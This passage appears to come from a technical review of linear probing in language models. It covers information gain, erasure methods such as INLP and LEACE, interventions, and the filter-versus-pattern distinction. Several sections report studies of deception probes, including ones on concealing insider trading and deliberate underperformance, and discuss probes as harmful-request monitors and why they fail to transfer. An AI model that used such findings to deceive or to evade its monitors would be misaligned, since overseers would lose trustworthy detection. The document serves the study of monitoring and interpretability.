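In this notation, the gain over an embedding B is

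I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

For grammatical relations, unlike part of speech, ELMo's two layers still differ on this measure. The gain was 1.00 bits at the first layer and 0.87 at the second, so access to the word does not fully explain the first layer's lead there.

The gain cannot exceed H_V(Y | B), the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. For the single positive and negative adjectives in Leung's experiment, the embeddings leave almost no uncertainty, so the conditional curve would be flat near zero. For negated adjectives, the embeddings leave one full bit of uncertainty, so the curve could show the rise over the first eight layers. It would then stay flat near one bit. If the probe reads only the last token, B should include the embeddings of all the words, as with the layer-0 baseline.

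Garg shows that gains from different datasets are hard to compare. In small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, the conditional gain in R² (the share of variance explained) for one statistical quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on a new kind of data. The most that any linear probe could have gained from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The models therefore recovered about 95% of the maximum in both cases, and the lower gain is not evidence of a worse representation. Within one dataset this maximum is the same for every layer, so dividing by it does not change their ranking. If the maximum is close to zero, however, the dataset cannot be used to distinguish the layers.

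### The margin

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. The margin also measures how far each example is from the boundary, so it can keep changing after the probe stops making errors. Wilam found that the margin rose for 128 of 164 Python constructs between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens of training, then fell for 149 of the 164 by the end of pretraining, while median accuracy barely changed.

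Raw margins are harder to compare across layers. If one layer's activations are the same as another's but eight times as long, its margins are eight times as large even though the classes overlap just as much. Margins measured by the probe's output, w · h + b, are also hard to compare. When a boundary separates all the training examples, logistic regression can always lower its loss by enlarging the weights, so the size of the output depends on when training stops or how strongly the researcher penalises large weights.

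A safer version divides the distance between the classes' average scores by the spread of scores within each class, using held-out examples. This is the separation D from the calculation with 4,096 weak coordinates, where D = 6.4 and D = 12.8 both gave almost perfect accuracy. D has no upper limit and doesn't depend on units. But it describes the average case, so a layer with a larger D may still misclassify more of the unusual examples. A confound can also increase D as easily as the concept can.

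### Transfer to other datasets

None of these measurements shows whether the probe has learned the concept or something that happens to accompany it in one dataset. Researchers can test this directly by training the probe on one dataset and scoring it on another. If they repeat this at every layer, accuracy on the second dataset may rise and fall where ordinary probe accuracy is flat.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports such a comparison for Llama-2-13b-chat, a 40-layer model, using about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets. The measure was recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Probes from layer 9 or earlier transferred poorly. Of the probes from layer 13 on, 36% recovered more than 80%, and the best, at layer 21, recovered 92.8% on average. However, this measure can overrate weak probes, because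 guessing also recovers 80% on a yes-or-no dataset where the best probe scores 62.5%.

A deception probe with a perfect score can still transfer badly. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of prompts that gave the same true fact, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated this design on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13.

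Bajwa and Poesio then tested five probes from layer 12 on new data. The best AUROC was 0.992 on the AI Liar dataset but 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the larger model. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the context differs, whereas in Roleplaying the answers themselves differ. A high transfer score can therefore mean only that the two datasets share a format. Bajwa and Poesio tested transfer only at layer 12, and the flat curve gave little reason to choose that layer over layer 18.

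Poor transfer does not show that the information is missing, either. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Roleplaying at layer 15 of the same model and tested it on three other deception datasets:

| Test data | Trained on Roleplaying | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
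| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately underperforming on a test | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The scores are AUROCs, and the probes in the last column used separate parts of each dataset for training and testing. A linear probe can find the distinction in all three datasets, but the direction learned from Roleplaying often doesn't capture it. When Yoo and Skapars restricted the Roleplaying probe to between 8 and 15 selected principal components, its score rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance. They used labels from the test datasets to choose the components, so a researcher without such labels might not reach these scores.

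*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for truth in Llama-3.3-70B. The study probed five kinds of true and false statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained and tested on the same kind had AUROCs above 0.95, and they transferred well to the other kinds. On sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, their AUROC was about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so a general direction exists, but probes trained on a single kind of statement did not recover it.

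One probe scored 0.28 on other datasets, far below chance. In its training data, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies. A probe that had learned literal truth from these labels would rank ordinary statements the wrong way round.

Comparing the directions of two probes is a less reliable test than measuring transfer. Random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, so 0.4 would be a strong resemblance. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) nevertheless found that most pairs of truth probes had a similarity below 0.5 and concluded that there is no universal direction for truth. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer between datasets. Giving more weight to directions in which the test activations vary a lot raised this to 98%.

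Training probes on more varied data often helps them transfer to other tasks. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that truth probes trained on one task failed on others, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a single dataset can be enough if confounds in the answers are removed. Simple training data can also work well. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

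Some researchers choose layers by how well probes transfer. Ying and colleagues picked layer 33 of their 80-layer model because probes there performed best across different kinds of truth, and Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from the same group's analysis of the smaller model. Good transfer is a good reason to read a probe at that layer, but the choice depends on which datasets the researcher includes.

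### Probes as detectors

Some uses of probes don't require locating a concept or explaining its causal role. A company that wants to catch harmful requests can train a probe on activations the model already computes, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. If the probe works equally well at every layer, the company can use whichever layer is most convenient. Accuracy is then the right thing to measure, as long as the test data resemble the requests the probe will be used on.

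A confound may be acceptable in a detector if it stays correlated with the target. A probe that detects harmful requests by their vocabulary is useful while people keep using that vocabulary, but it will fail when they rephrase their requests. For a detector, accuracy on realistic new data therefore matters more than gaining another fraction of a percent on the original test set.

A detector also needs to raise few false alarms, and a high AUROC can hide a false alarm problem when harmful cases are rare. If the scores in both classes are bell-shaped and equally spread, a probe with an AUROC of about 0.995 can catch 90% of harmful conversations while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Among a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, it would flag 90 harmful and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This may be good enough for choosing which conversations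 to send to a slower, more careful system, but not for blocking users automatically.

A direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for controlling the model's behaviour. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened this preference, while the general direction slightly weakened it. They conclude that general truth directions may be enough for monitoring a model, but changing its behaviour seems to require more specific ones.

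## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that transfers well to new data can't show that the network uses what the probe reads, because training and scoring a probe don't change the network.

A model can leave decodable information unused for several reasons. The information may be a by-product of a computation that serves another purpose. It may also be present too late to affect the output. After the last attention layer of a language model, the vectors at earlier positions can no longer affect the next token, yet a probe on them may still be perfectly accurate. Or the information may lie in directions that later layers ignore. Each layer multiplies its input by weight matrices, and if a matrix W gives Wv = 0 for some direction v, moving the activation along v doesn't change the product.

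### A property the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately produced such a by-product. They trained small networks on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this sample, it can't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both networks for tense. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

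These are the probe accuracies, in percent, for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four types of network, making a property useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

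The networks were far simpler than current language models, and the probe had a hidden layer, so it was not linear. The automatic tense labels agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. Researchers can rarely repeat this design with a language model, because almost any property of text helps to predict some of the words in a huge training set. They therefore usually remove the information from a trained network's activations and see what happens to the output.

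### Erasing a concept

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes-or-no concept, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction w.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w · h)w. The new activations have no component along w, so this probe now gives them all the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, project out its direction as well, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

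One round of projection may not be enough. For example, two independent coordinates might each have class averages that differ by 1, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best linear probe weights the first coordinate four times as heavily as the second and is right about 71% of the time. Projecting out the probe's direction, (4, 1), leaves only the direction (1, −4). The class averages still differ along it, so a second probe is right about 57% of the time. Projecting out that direction too removes both coordinates completely.

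A better choice is to remove the direction that connects the two class averages, here (1, 1). A single projection is enough because it gives the classes the same average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this method with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word embeddings. The single projection blocked linear probes about as well as INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

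*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) derives the erasure that changes the activations least. It relies on the fact that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess, as measured by its average loss, exactly when the covariance between the activation and the label is zero. For a yes-or-no label, this again means equal class averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ),

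where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Reading from the right, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that lies along the difference between the class averages, and Σ^(1/2) converts this part back to the original scale before LEACE subtracts it. Among all erasures that consist of a linear map and a constant shift, this one has the smallest average squared change. In the example with two coordinates, the change is 2.1 for LEACE, 3.0 for projecting out the difference between the averages, and 5.5 for two rounds of INLP.

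LEACE removes only what linear probes can use. If a concept applies when two coordinates agree, both classes already have the same average, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged and a later nonlinear layer can still compute the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can keep some power to rank examples after LEACE, because two groups with equal averages can have differently shaped distributions and an AUROC other than 0.5.

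### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's final vectors, passed the result to the layer that predicts the word at each position, and measured how often the prediction was still right.

Removing any directions might lower the model's accuracy, so one control removes the same number of random directions. A second control gives the model the correct label for the erased property and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

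| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

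Word accuracy was about 94% before any information was erased. A probe can find where phrases start and end with 83% to 85% accuracy, against 59% for always choosing the more common answer, yet erasing this information did not lower word accuracy. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions, and adding the part-of-speech labels back raised it to 97%. This is good evidence that the final layer relies on part of speech, or at least on information that the label can replace.

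The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves little of the original vector, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 74%. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but a 5-point difference from the random control is weak evidence for this.

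The paper also reports that probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the importance of a property. With only six properties, this is weak evidence, and the phrase boundaries are a more convincing counterexample.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before anything was erased. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 55%. Erasing phrase boundaries now had a slight effect, with losses of 0.8 and 1.5 points compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task as well as the layer.

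### Collateral damage and backup routes

Performance can drop after erasure even if the model doesn't use the concept. Erasing a concept also removes part of whatever correlates with it. If most harmful requests in a dataset are also rude, for example, erasing harmfulness will remove some information about rudeness. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, addresses one version of this problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. INLP also shortens the activations with every round, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that enough rounds reduce them to zero. Later layers may then fail because they never received such inputs in training.

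If erasing a concept does not reduce performance, the network may still use it. It may have used the concept in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain their result for phrase boundaries, or it may rely on a nonlinear form that the erasure left intact. The information may also be present at two positions, and if a later layer can use either one, erasing only one changes nothing. A researcher who tests them separately will then wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. This is likely in transformers because attention lets later layers copy the information again from other tokens. Erasing the concept at every position and layer removes these copies, but does more damage to other information.

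If erasing the linear information at a site doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model can do without that information there. A drop in performance shows that the model depends on something the erasure removed, and good controls narrow down what that is.

### Layers with equal accuracy and unequal effects

Repeating an intervention at each layer gives a curve to compare with the probe curve. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the two curves are very different for Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model that processes images and text. The study tested whether the model relies on visual information even when a task contains only text. One task was to determine whether following written directions leads back to the starting point. The control task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "True and not False".

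Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two tasks apart from the activation at the last input token. They also computed a direction v, the difference between the mean embedding of all text tokens and the mean embedding of all image tokens. They then replaced the hidden state h with h − (v · h)v at one layer while the model worked on 250 questions per task.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Change in navigation accuracy |
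|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.000 | at most −6.0 points |
| 5 | 1.000 | −27.6 points |
| 6 | 1.000 | −20.8 points |
| 7 | 1.000 | −21.2 points |
| 20 | 1.000 | +0.8 points (separate run) |

At layer 5, accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, making the difference between the two tasks' changes in accuracy 33.2 points. Probe accuracy was the same at every layer, so it did not show the large difference between layers 5 and 20. A probe that read only the component along v was more informative, since its average accuracy fell to 0.68 over layers 16 to 31. But it could not single out layer 5, because its accuracy was perfect there and still averaged 0.98 over layers 7 to 15.

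Removing random directions is a weak control if it changes the activations less than removing v does. Zhang and colleagues therefore also enlarged the random removals until they changed the activations by as much as removing v did. Over layers 0 to 7, removing v moved the tasks apart by 15.2 points, compared with an average of −1.9 for the enlarged random removals. Elazar and colleagues matched only the number of directions removed.

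The probe could succeed from vocabulary alone, since one task contains words like "left" and the other words like "True", so the probe and the intervention don't test the same concept. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the separate run, the same removal at layer 5 lowered accuracy by only 13.2 points. Navigation accuracy fell from 42% to about 14% on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would give about 50%. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the removal may have made such failures more common instead of harming spatial reasoning. Neither weakness explains why the removal had no effect at layer 20.

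In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, probes decode information whose removal does not specifically harm spatial tasks. The model processes images differently for the two purposes, so Zhang and colleagues computed a separate text-versus-image direction for each. A probe given only the activation's component along the interpretation direction told the tasks apart with 0.70 to 0.74 accuracy at layers 25 to 27, and a probe on the whole activation reached at least 0.999 at every layer. But partly removing that direction from layers 21 to 27 did not harm the spatial task more than the control. Removing 16 directions lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on controls, so the information seems to be mixed up with capacities the model needs for everything.

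The generation direction had a selective effect of 16.8 points. With that direction removed, amplifying the 16 interpretation directions recovered 6.9 points on spatial tasks and 5.1 points on controls. This could mean that the interpretation directions act as a backup, or that amplifying them improves performance generally.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with a strong effect was a poor basis for decoding. Probing along it at layer 8 distinguished navigation from logical expressions with an accuracy of 0.54, compared with an average of 0.83 for random directions. Removing it at that layer lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points without harming performance on a logic task. But the removal barely affected navigation in this model, so the probe and the intervention again concerned different tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested ten configurations from six model families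 but compared probes and interventions in this detail for only three models.

### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested the same concept with both methods. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. This type of model cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. An additional summary token collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token.

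They trained linear probes to predict the count from the summary token, from patches containing an object, and from background patches. They also used interchange interventions, in which one runs the network on one input while replacing part of its activation with the value from another input. This is also called activation patching. Here they replaced the whole vector of a token. (Distributed alignment search instead learns which part of the vector to swap.)

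Probe accuracy on the summary token exceeded 90% by the middle layers. But replacing the summary token in a run on a one-object image with the one from a two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2 only when the swap was made in the last layers.

The object patches showed the opposite pattern. Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and another contains only A. If A's vector describes only A, replacing it in the one-object run with A's vector from the two-object run should not change the answer. In the middle layers, this replacement changed the answer to 2, although probes on object patches were still inaccurate there. By the last layers, these probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but replacing the patches no longer had any effect.

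| Token | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Decodable, replacement has no effect | Decodable, replacement changes the answer |
| Object patch | Weakly decodable, replacement changes the answer | Decodable, replacement has no effect |

The count in the object patches clearly comes too late to be used, because by then the model has already passed what it needs to the summary token. The summary token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention may still be writing to it from the patches, which in this experiment belong to the image with the other count. This could overwrite the replaced value even if the network would normally use it.

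The middle-layer patches also seem to contain only a rough count. When one image had three objects and the other had one, replacing the shared object's vector raised the model's answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the general pattern in 20 pairs of artificial images, using one small model.

Classifiers of ordinary photographs show a similar mismatch, though less neatly by layer. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups, according to how active they were and how much more they responded to one class than to others. They trained a probe on each group and then switched the group off. Units that responded less to a class than to the others were very useful to a probe, but switching them off did not stop the network from recognising the class. The groups that mattered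 most for recognition were both selective and highly active. In AlexNet, probe accuracy tended to increase with depth, but the most important group for bookcases was in a middle layer and the one for juncos, a kind of bird, was in the second-to-last layer.

### Features behind the probe and behind the output

In the circuit study *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues distinguished more finely between what a probe reads and what the model uses. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute that breaks the computation into many features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's next token. They then switched off the features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the next token, or to both, and counted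 how often the most likely next token changed.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were:

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Tokens changed: probe-only features off | Tokens changed: shared features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.9% | 0% | 78% |
| Sentiment | 63.0% | 0% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 76.5% | 0% | 58% |
| Truthfulness | 55.2% | 0% | 17% |

Switching off the features that contributed only to the output changed the token in every case and hardly affected the probe's score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits that represent a concept are separate from those that generate the text.

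The zeros partly follow from the definition of the probe-only set, which excludes every feature that the tracing had linked to the next token. For truthfulness in Llama, the probe was barely better than guessing, and switching off its 11 or so features did not change the probe's score. The shared features are evidence against a complete separation, since they contribute to the probe and often change the output. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, probe-only features also changed no tokens for three of the concepts, but they changed 25% for truthfulness. The test covers 50 prompts per concept and only the next token, so a feature that affects the text a sentence later would count as irrelevant.

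The study shows that a large part of a probe's score can come from features with no immediate effect on the output. For toxicity in Gemma, switching off the probe-only features reduced the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any output tokens.

### Good decoding with weak control

Some experiments change the activation along the direction used for decoding. Davide and Collovà did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) with Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English. They examined 25 cases where the model went along with a falsehood in the prompt even though they could still find traces of the right answer in its activations. A truth probe was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected none of the 25 answers. Removing a direction linked to the false word at layers 19 to 29 corrected 11.

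Davide and Collovà take this as proof that decodability does not imply causal control. The comparison is a poor test of that claim, because erasing information about truth would be unlikely to make a model more truthful even if the model relied on that information. The two removals also took place at different layers.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) ran a better-matched comparison on four language models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They looked for directions that encode an item's parent, meaning the category or region it belongs to, such as Japan for Tokyo. Accuracy was the share of held-out items whose parent they could identify from these directions. To test whether the directions controlled the model's output, they subtracted the real parent's direction at every layer, added another parent's, and checked whether the model then gave the new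 parent a higher probability.

For living things, accuracy was 0.90 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.80 in Qwen3 14B, but the intervention succeeded in 65% of cases in the Llama model and 12% in the Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted directions succeeded in 56% of cases, while random changes of the same size almost never worked. Directions fitted to one subject area, such as places, often remained useful for decoding in another, but had much less effect on the output there.

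The models had answered all the test items correctly, so Qwen3 14B must use information about parents in some form. The low success rate therefore shows that Sakata and colleagues could decode the parent along directions that gave them little control over the answer, not that the model doesn't use the information. A probe's direction can also give little control over the answer if the model uses a different direction.

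## Why can an accurate probe miss the direction the model uses?

If pushing an activation along a probe's direction doesn't change the output, the network may not use the concept, as in the experiments on idle information. Or the push may have missed the part of the activation that the network uses. The direction that best decodes a concept often differs from the direction in which activations change as the concept changes, because a probe also has to cancel noise.

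### A perfect probe that changes almost nothing

Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = 0.1n,

where y is the concept (+1 or −1) and n is unrelated noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The later layers read only x₁. A probe that also reads only x₁ is right 84% of the time, because the noise sometimes outweighs the concept.

A better probe uses x₂ to measure the noise and subtract it. With the weights w = (0.1, −1), its score is

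w · x = 0.1(y + n) − 0.1n = 0.1y.

The sign of the probe's score always matches y, so its accuracy is 100% on held-out examples too. But the probe puts its larger weight on x₂, which contains no information about y by itself and has no effect on the model's output.

Now take an input with y = −1 and replace its component along w with the one from an input with y = +1. The score has to rise from −0.1 to 0.1, so the activation changes by

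(0.2 / (w · w)) w = (0.2 / 1.01) · (0.1, −1) ≈ (0.0198, −0.198).

The intervention moves x₁ by 0.0198, only about 1% of the 2 it would move if y itself changed. The output hardly changes, so a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use y, although y is the only signal it uses.

Erasing the probe's direction is no better, since this changes x₁ by only about 0.01. A large enough push along w would work, but moving x₁ by 2 this way also moves x₂ by 20, which is 200 of its standard deviations. In a real network, such an extreme value could disrupt later layers in unrelated ways.

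### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter (the weights that extract a signal) from a pattern (how the measurements change with the signal). A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress noise, so a large weight may serve either purpose. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights might cut the wrong part of the brain.

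Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two classes, shows how the two are related. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. The pattern is μ₁ − μ₀. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives the filter, which puts less weight on directions that vary a lot for other reasons and more weight on quiet ones. If both classes are bell-shaped and have the same covariance, no other classifier is more accurate, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. Filter and pattern point the same way if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but usually not otherwise.

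In the two-coordinate example, the pattern is (2, 0) and the filter is (0.1, −1). (Strictly, Σ has no inverse here because x₂ reveals the noise exactly. Adding a little independent noise to each coordinate solves this, and the filter approaches (0.1, −1) as that noise shrinks.)

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the pattern from any linear probe. If s = w · x is the probe's score and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, the pattern is

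a = Σₓw / Var(s).

Each entry of the pattern a is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, a = (10, 0). Raising the score by 0.2 along this pattern moves x₁ by 0.2 × 10 = 2, which matches the real change, and leaves x₂ unchanged.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern, while the patterns they calculated from the classifiers correlated 0.96 to 0.99 with it.

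### Regularisation and faithfulness

Researchers often regularise a probe, which means that they penalise large weights during training. The ridge penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. In linear discriminant analysis, it replaces Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This limits how much weight a quiet direction can get. In the two-coordinate example, the probe's direction becomes (0.01 + λ, −0.1), with these results:

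| λ | Accuracy | Average change in x₁ after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 86.4% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 84.4% | 1.98 |
| Very large | 84.1% | 2.00 |

A researcher who chose λ by accuracy would pick the probe with the least effect on the model. Haufe and colleagues argue that regularisation does not make a filter interpretable. In their simulation, a squared-weight penalty tuned for prediction raised the filter's correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to only 0.76.

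Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, chose λ by the results of interventions instead. Their probes predict numbers, not yes-or-no labels, by minimising the squared error plus the ridge penalty. They tested two networks:

- A transformer with 4 layers and a width of 64 had learned to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best predictions require an estimate of how probable each hidden state is, and the probe reads this estimate. The correct prediction follows exactly from the estimate, so the researchers knew what each intervention should do.
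- Llama-2-7B predicted the decade in which a named person was born, given a sentence that ended in "born in 19". The probe read the birth year from the last token of the name at layer 8, using 8,000 people. The intervention swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people, which should change one person's predicted decade to the other's.

For comparison, they also used distributed alignment search, which fits a direction to the outcomes of interventions.

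| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| | Fitted to interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| | Fitted to interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

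The unregularised probes had the lowest decoding error, but intervening along their directions had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, their intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe only halved this error, but that was about nine tenths of the improvement from a direction fitted to interventions. The ridge directions were within 30 degrees of the fitted ones, while the unregularised directions were 85 to 90 degrees away.

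To explain the failure, Emneby and colleagues split the activations into principal components. With n examples, a probe gives each component the weight

(covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n).

A component unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance. If the component hardly varies, dividing by its variance turns this small covariance into a large weight. For example, with 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.3 with the target gets 0.15. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best in Llama, the unrelated component's weight falls to about 0.0001, and the correlated component's weight falls to about 0.11.

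Chance covariances don't carry over to new data, so a held-out test can expose them. In Llama, the unregularised probe's error was 0.05 on its training examples and 0.38 on held-out ones, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence about probes that stay accurate on new data.

The small transformer is better evidence. The unregularised probe's held-out error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet it had almost no effect on the output. This is an extreme case of the two-coordinate example. About 92% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, which may be just rounding error.

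Too large a penalty also made interventions in Llama less effective. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone, so components with a very large variance tend to get larger weights. Llama's largest component had a variance of 25,570, so its covariance with an unrelated target would typically be about 1.8 by chance, three times the genuine covariance of 0.6 in the example above. This may explain why an intermediate penalty worked best.

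### The difference of means

A simpler remedy is to skip the filter and shift the activations along the difference between the class averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried this in *The Geometry of Truth* with true and false statements in Llama 2 models. They trained probes on one kind of statement, such as claims about which country a city is in, then shifted the activations along the probe's direction while the model judged whether translations from Spanish were correct. They scored the effect as 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

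In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction learned from the city statements had an effect of 0.13 on false statements and 0.19 on true ones. The difference-of-means direction had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. It also had the larger effect in all eight other comparisons in this model, with other training sets. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it had the larger effect in only seven of ten comparisons, often by a small margin.

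Part of the gap comes from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. When a probe is tilted away from the difference of means, a shorter vector is enough to do this. In the two-coordinate example, the probe's vector has length 0.2 and the difference of means has length 2.

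A large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text, without using any factual statements. In the smaller model, the difference-of-means direction from this training had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest this is because true translations are also much more probable than false ones.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment more fairly in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the strength of each push so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They computed the directions as (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which varies from the filter at small λ to the difference of means at large λ.

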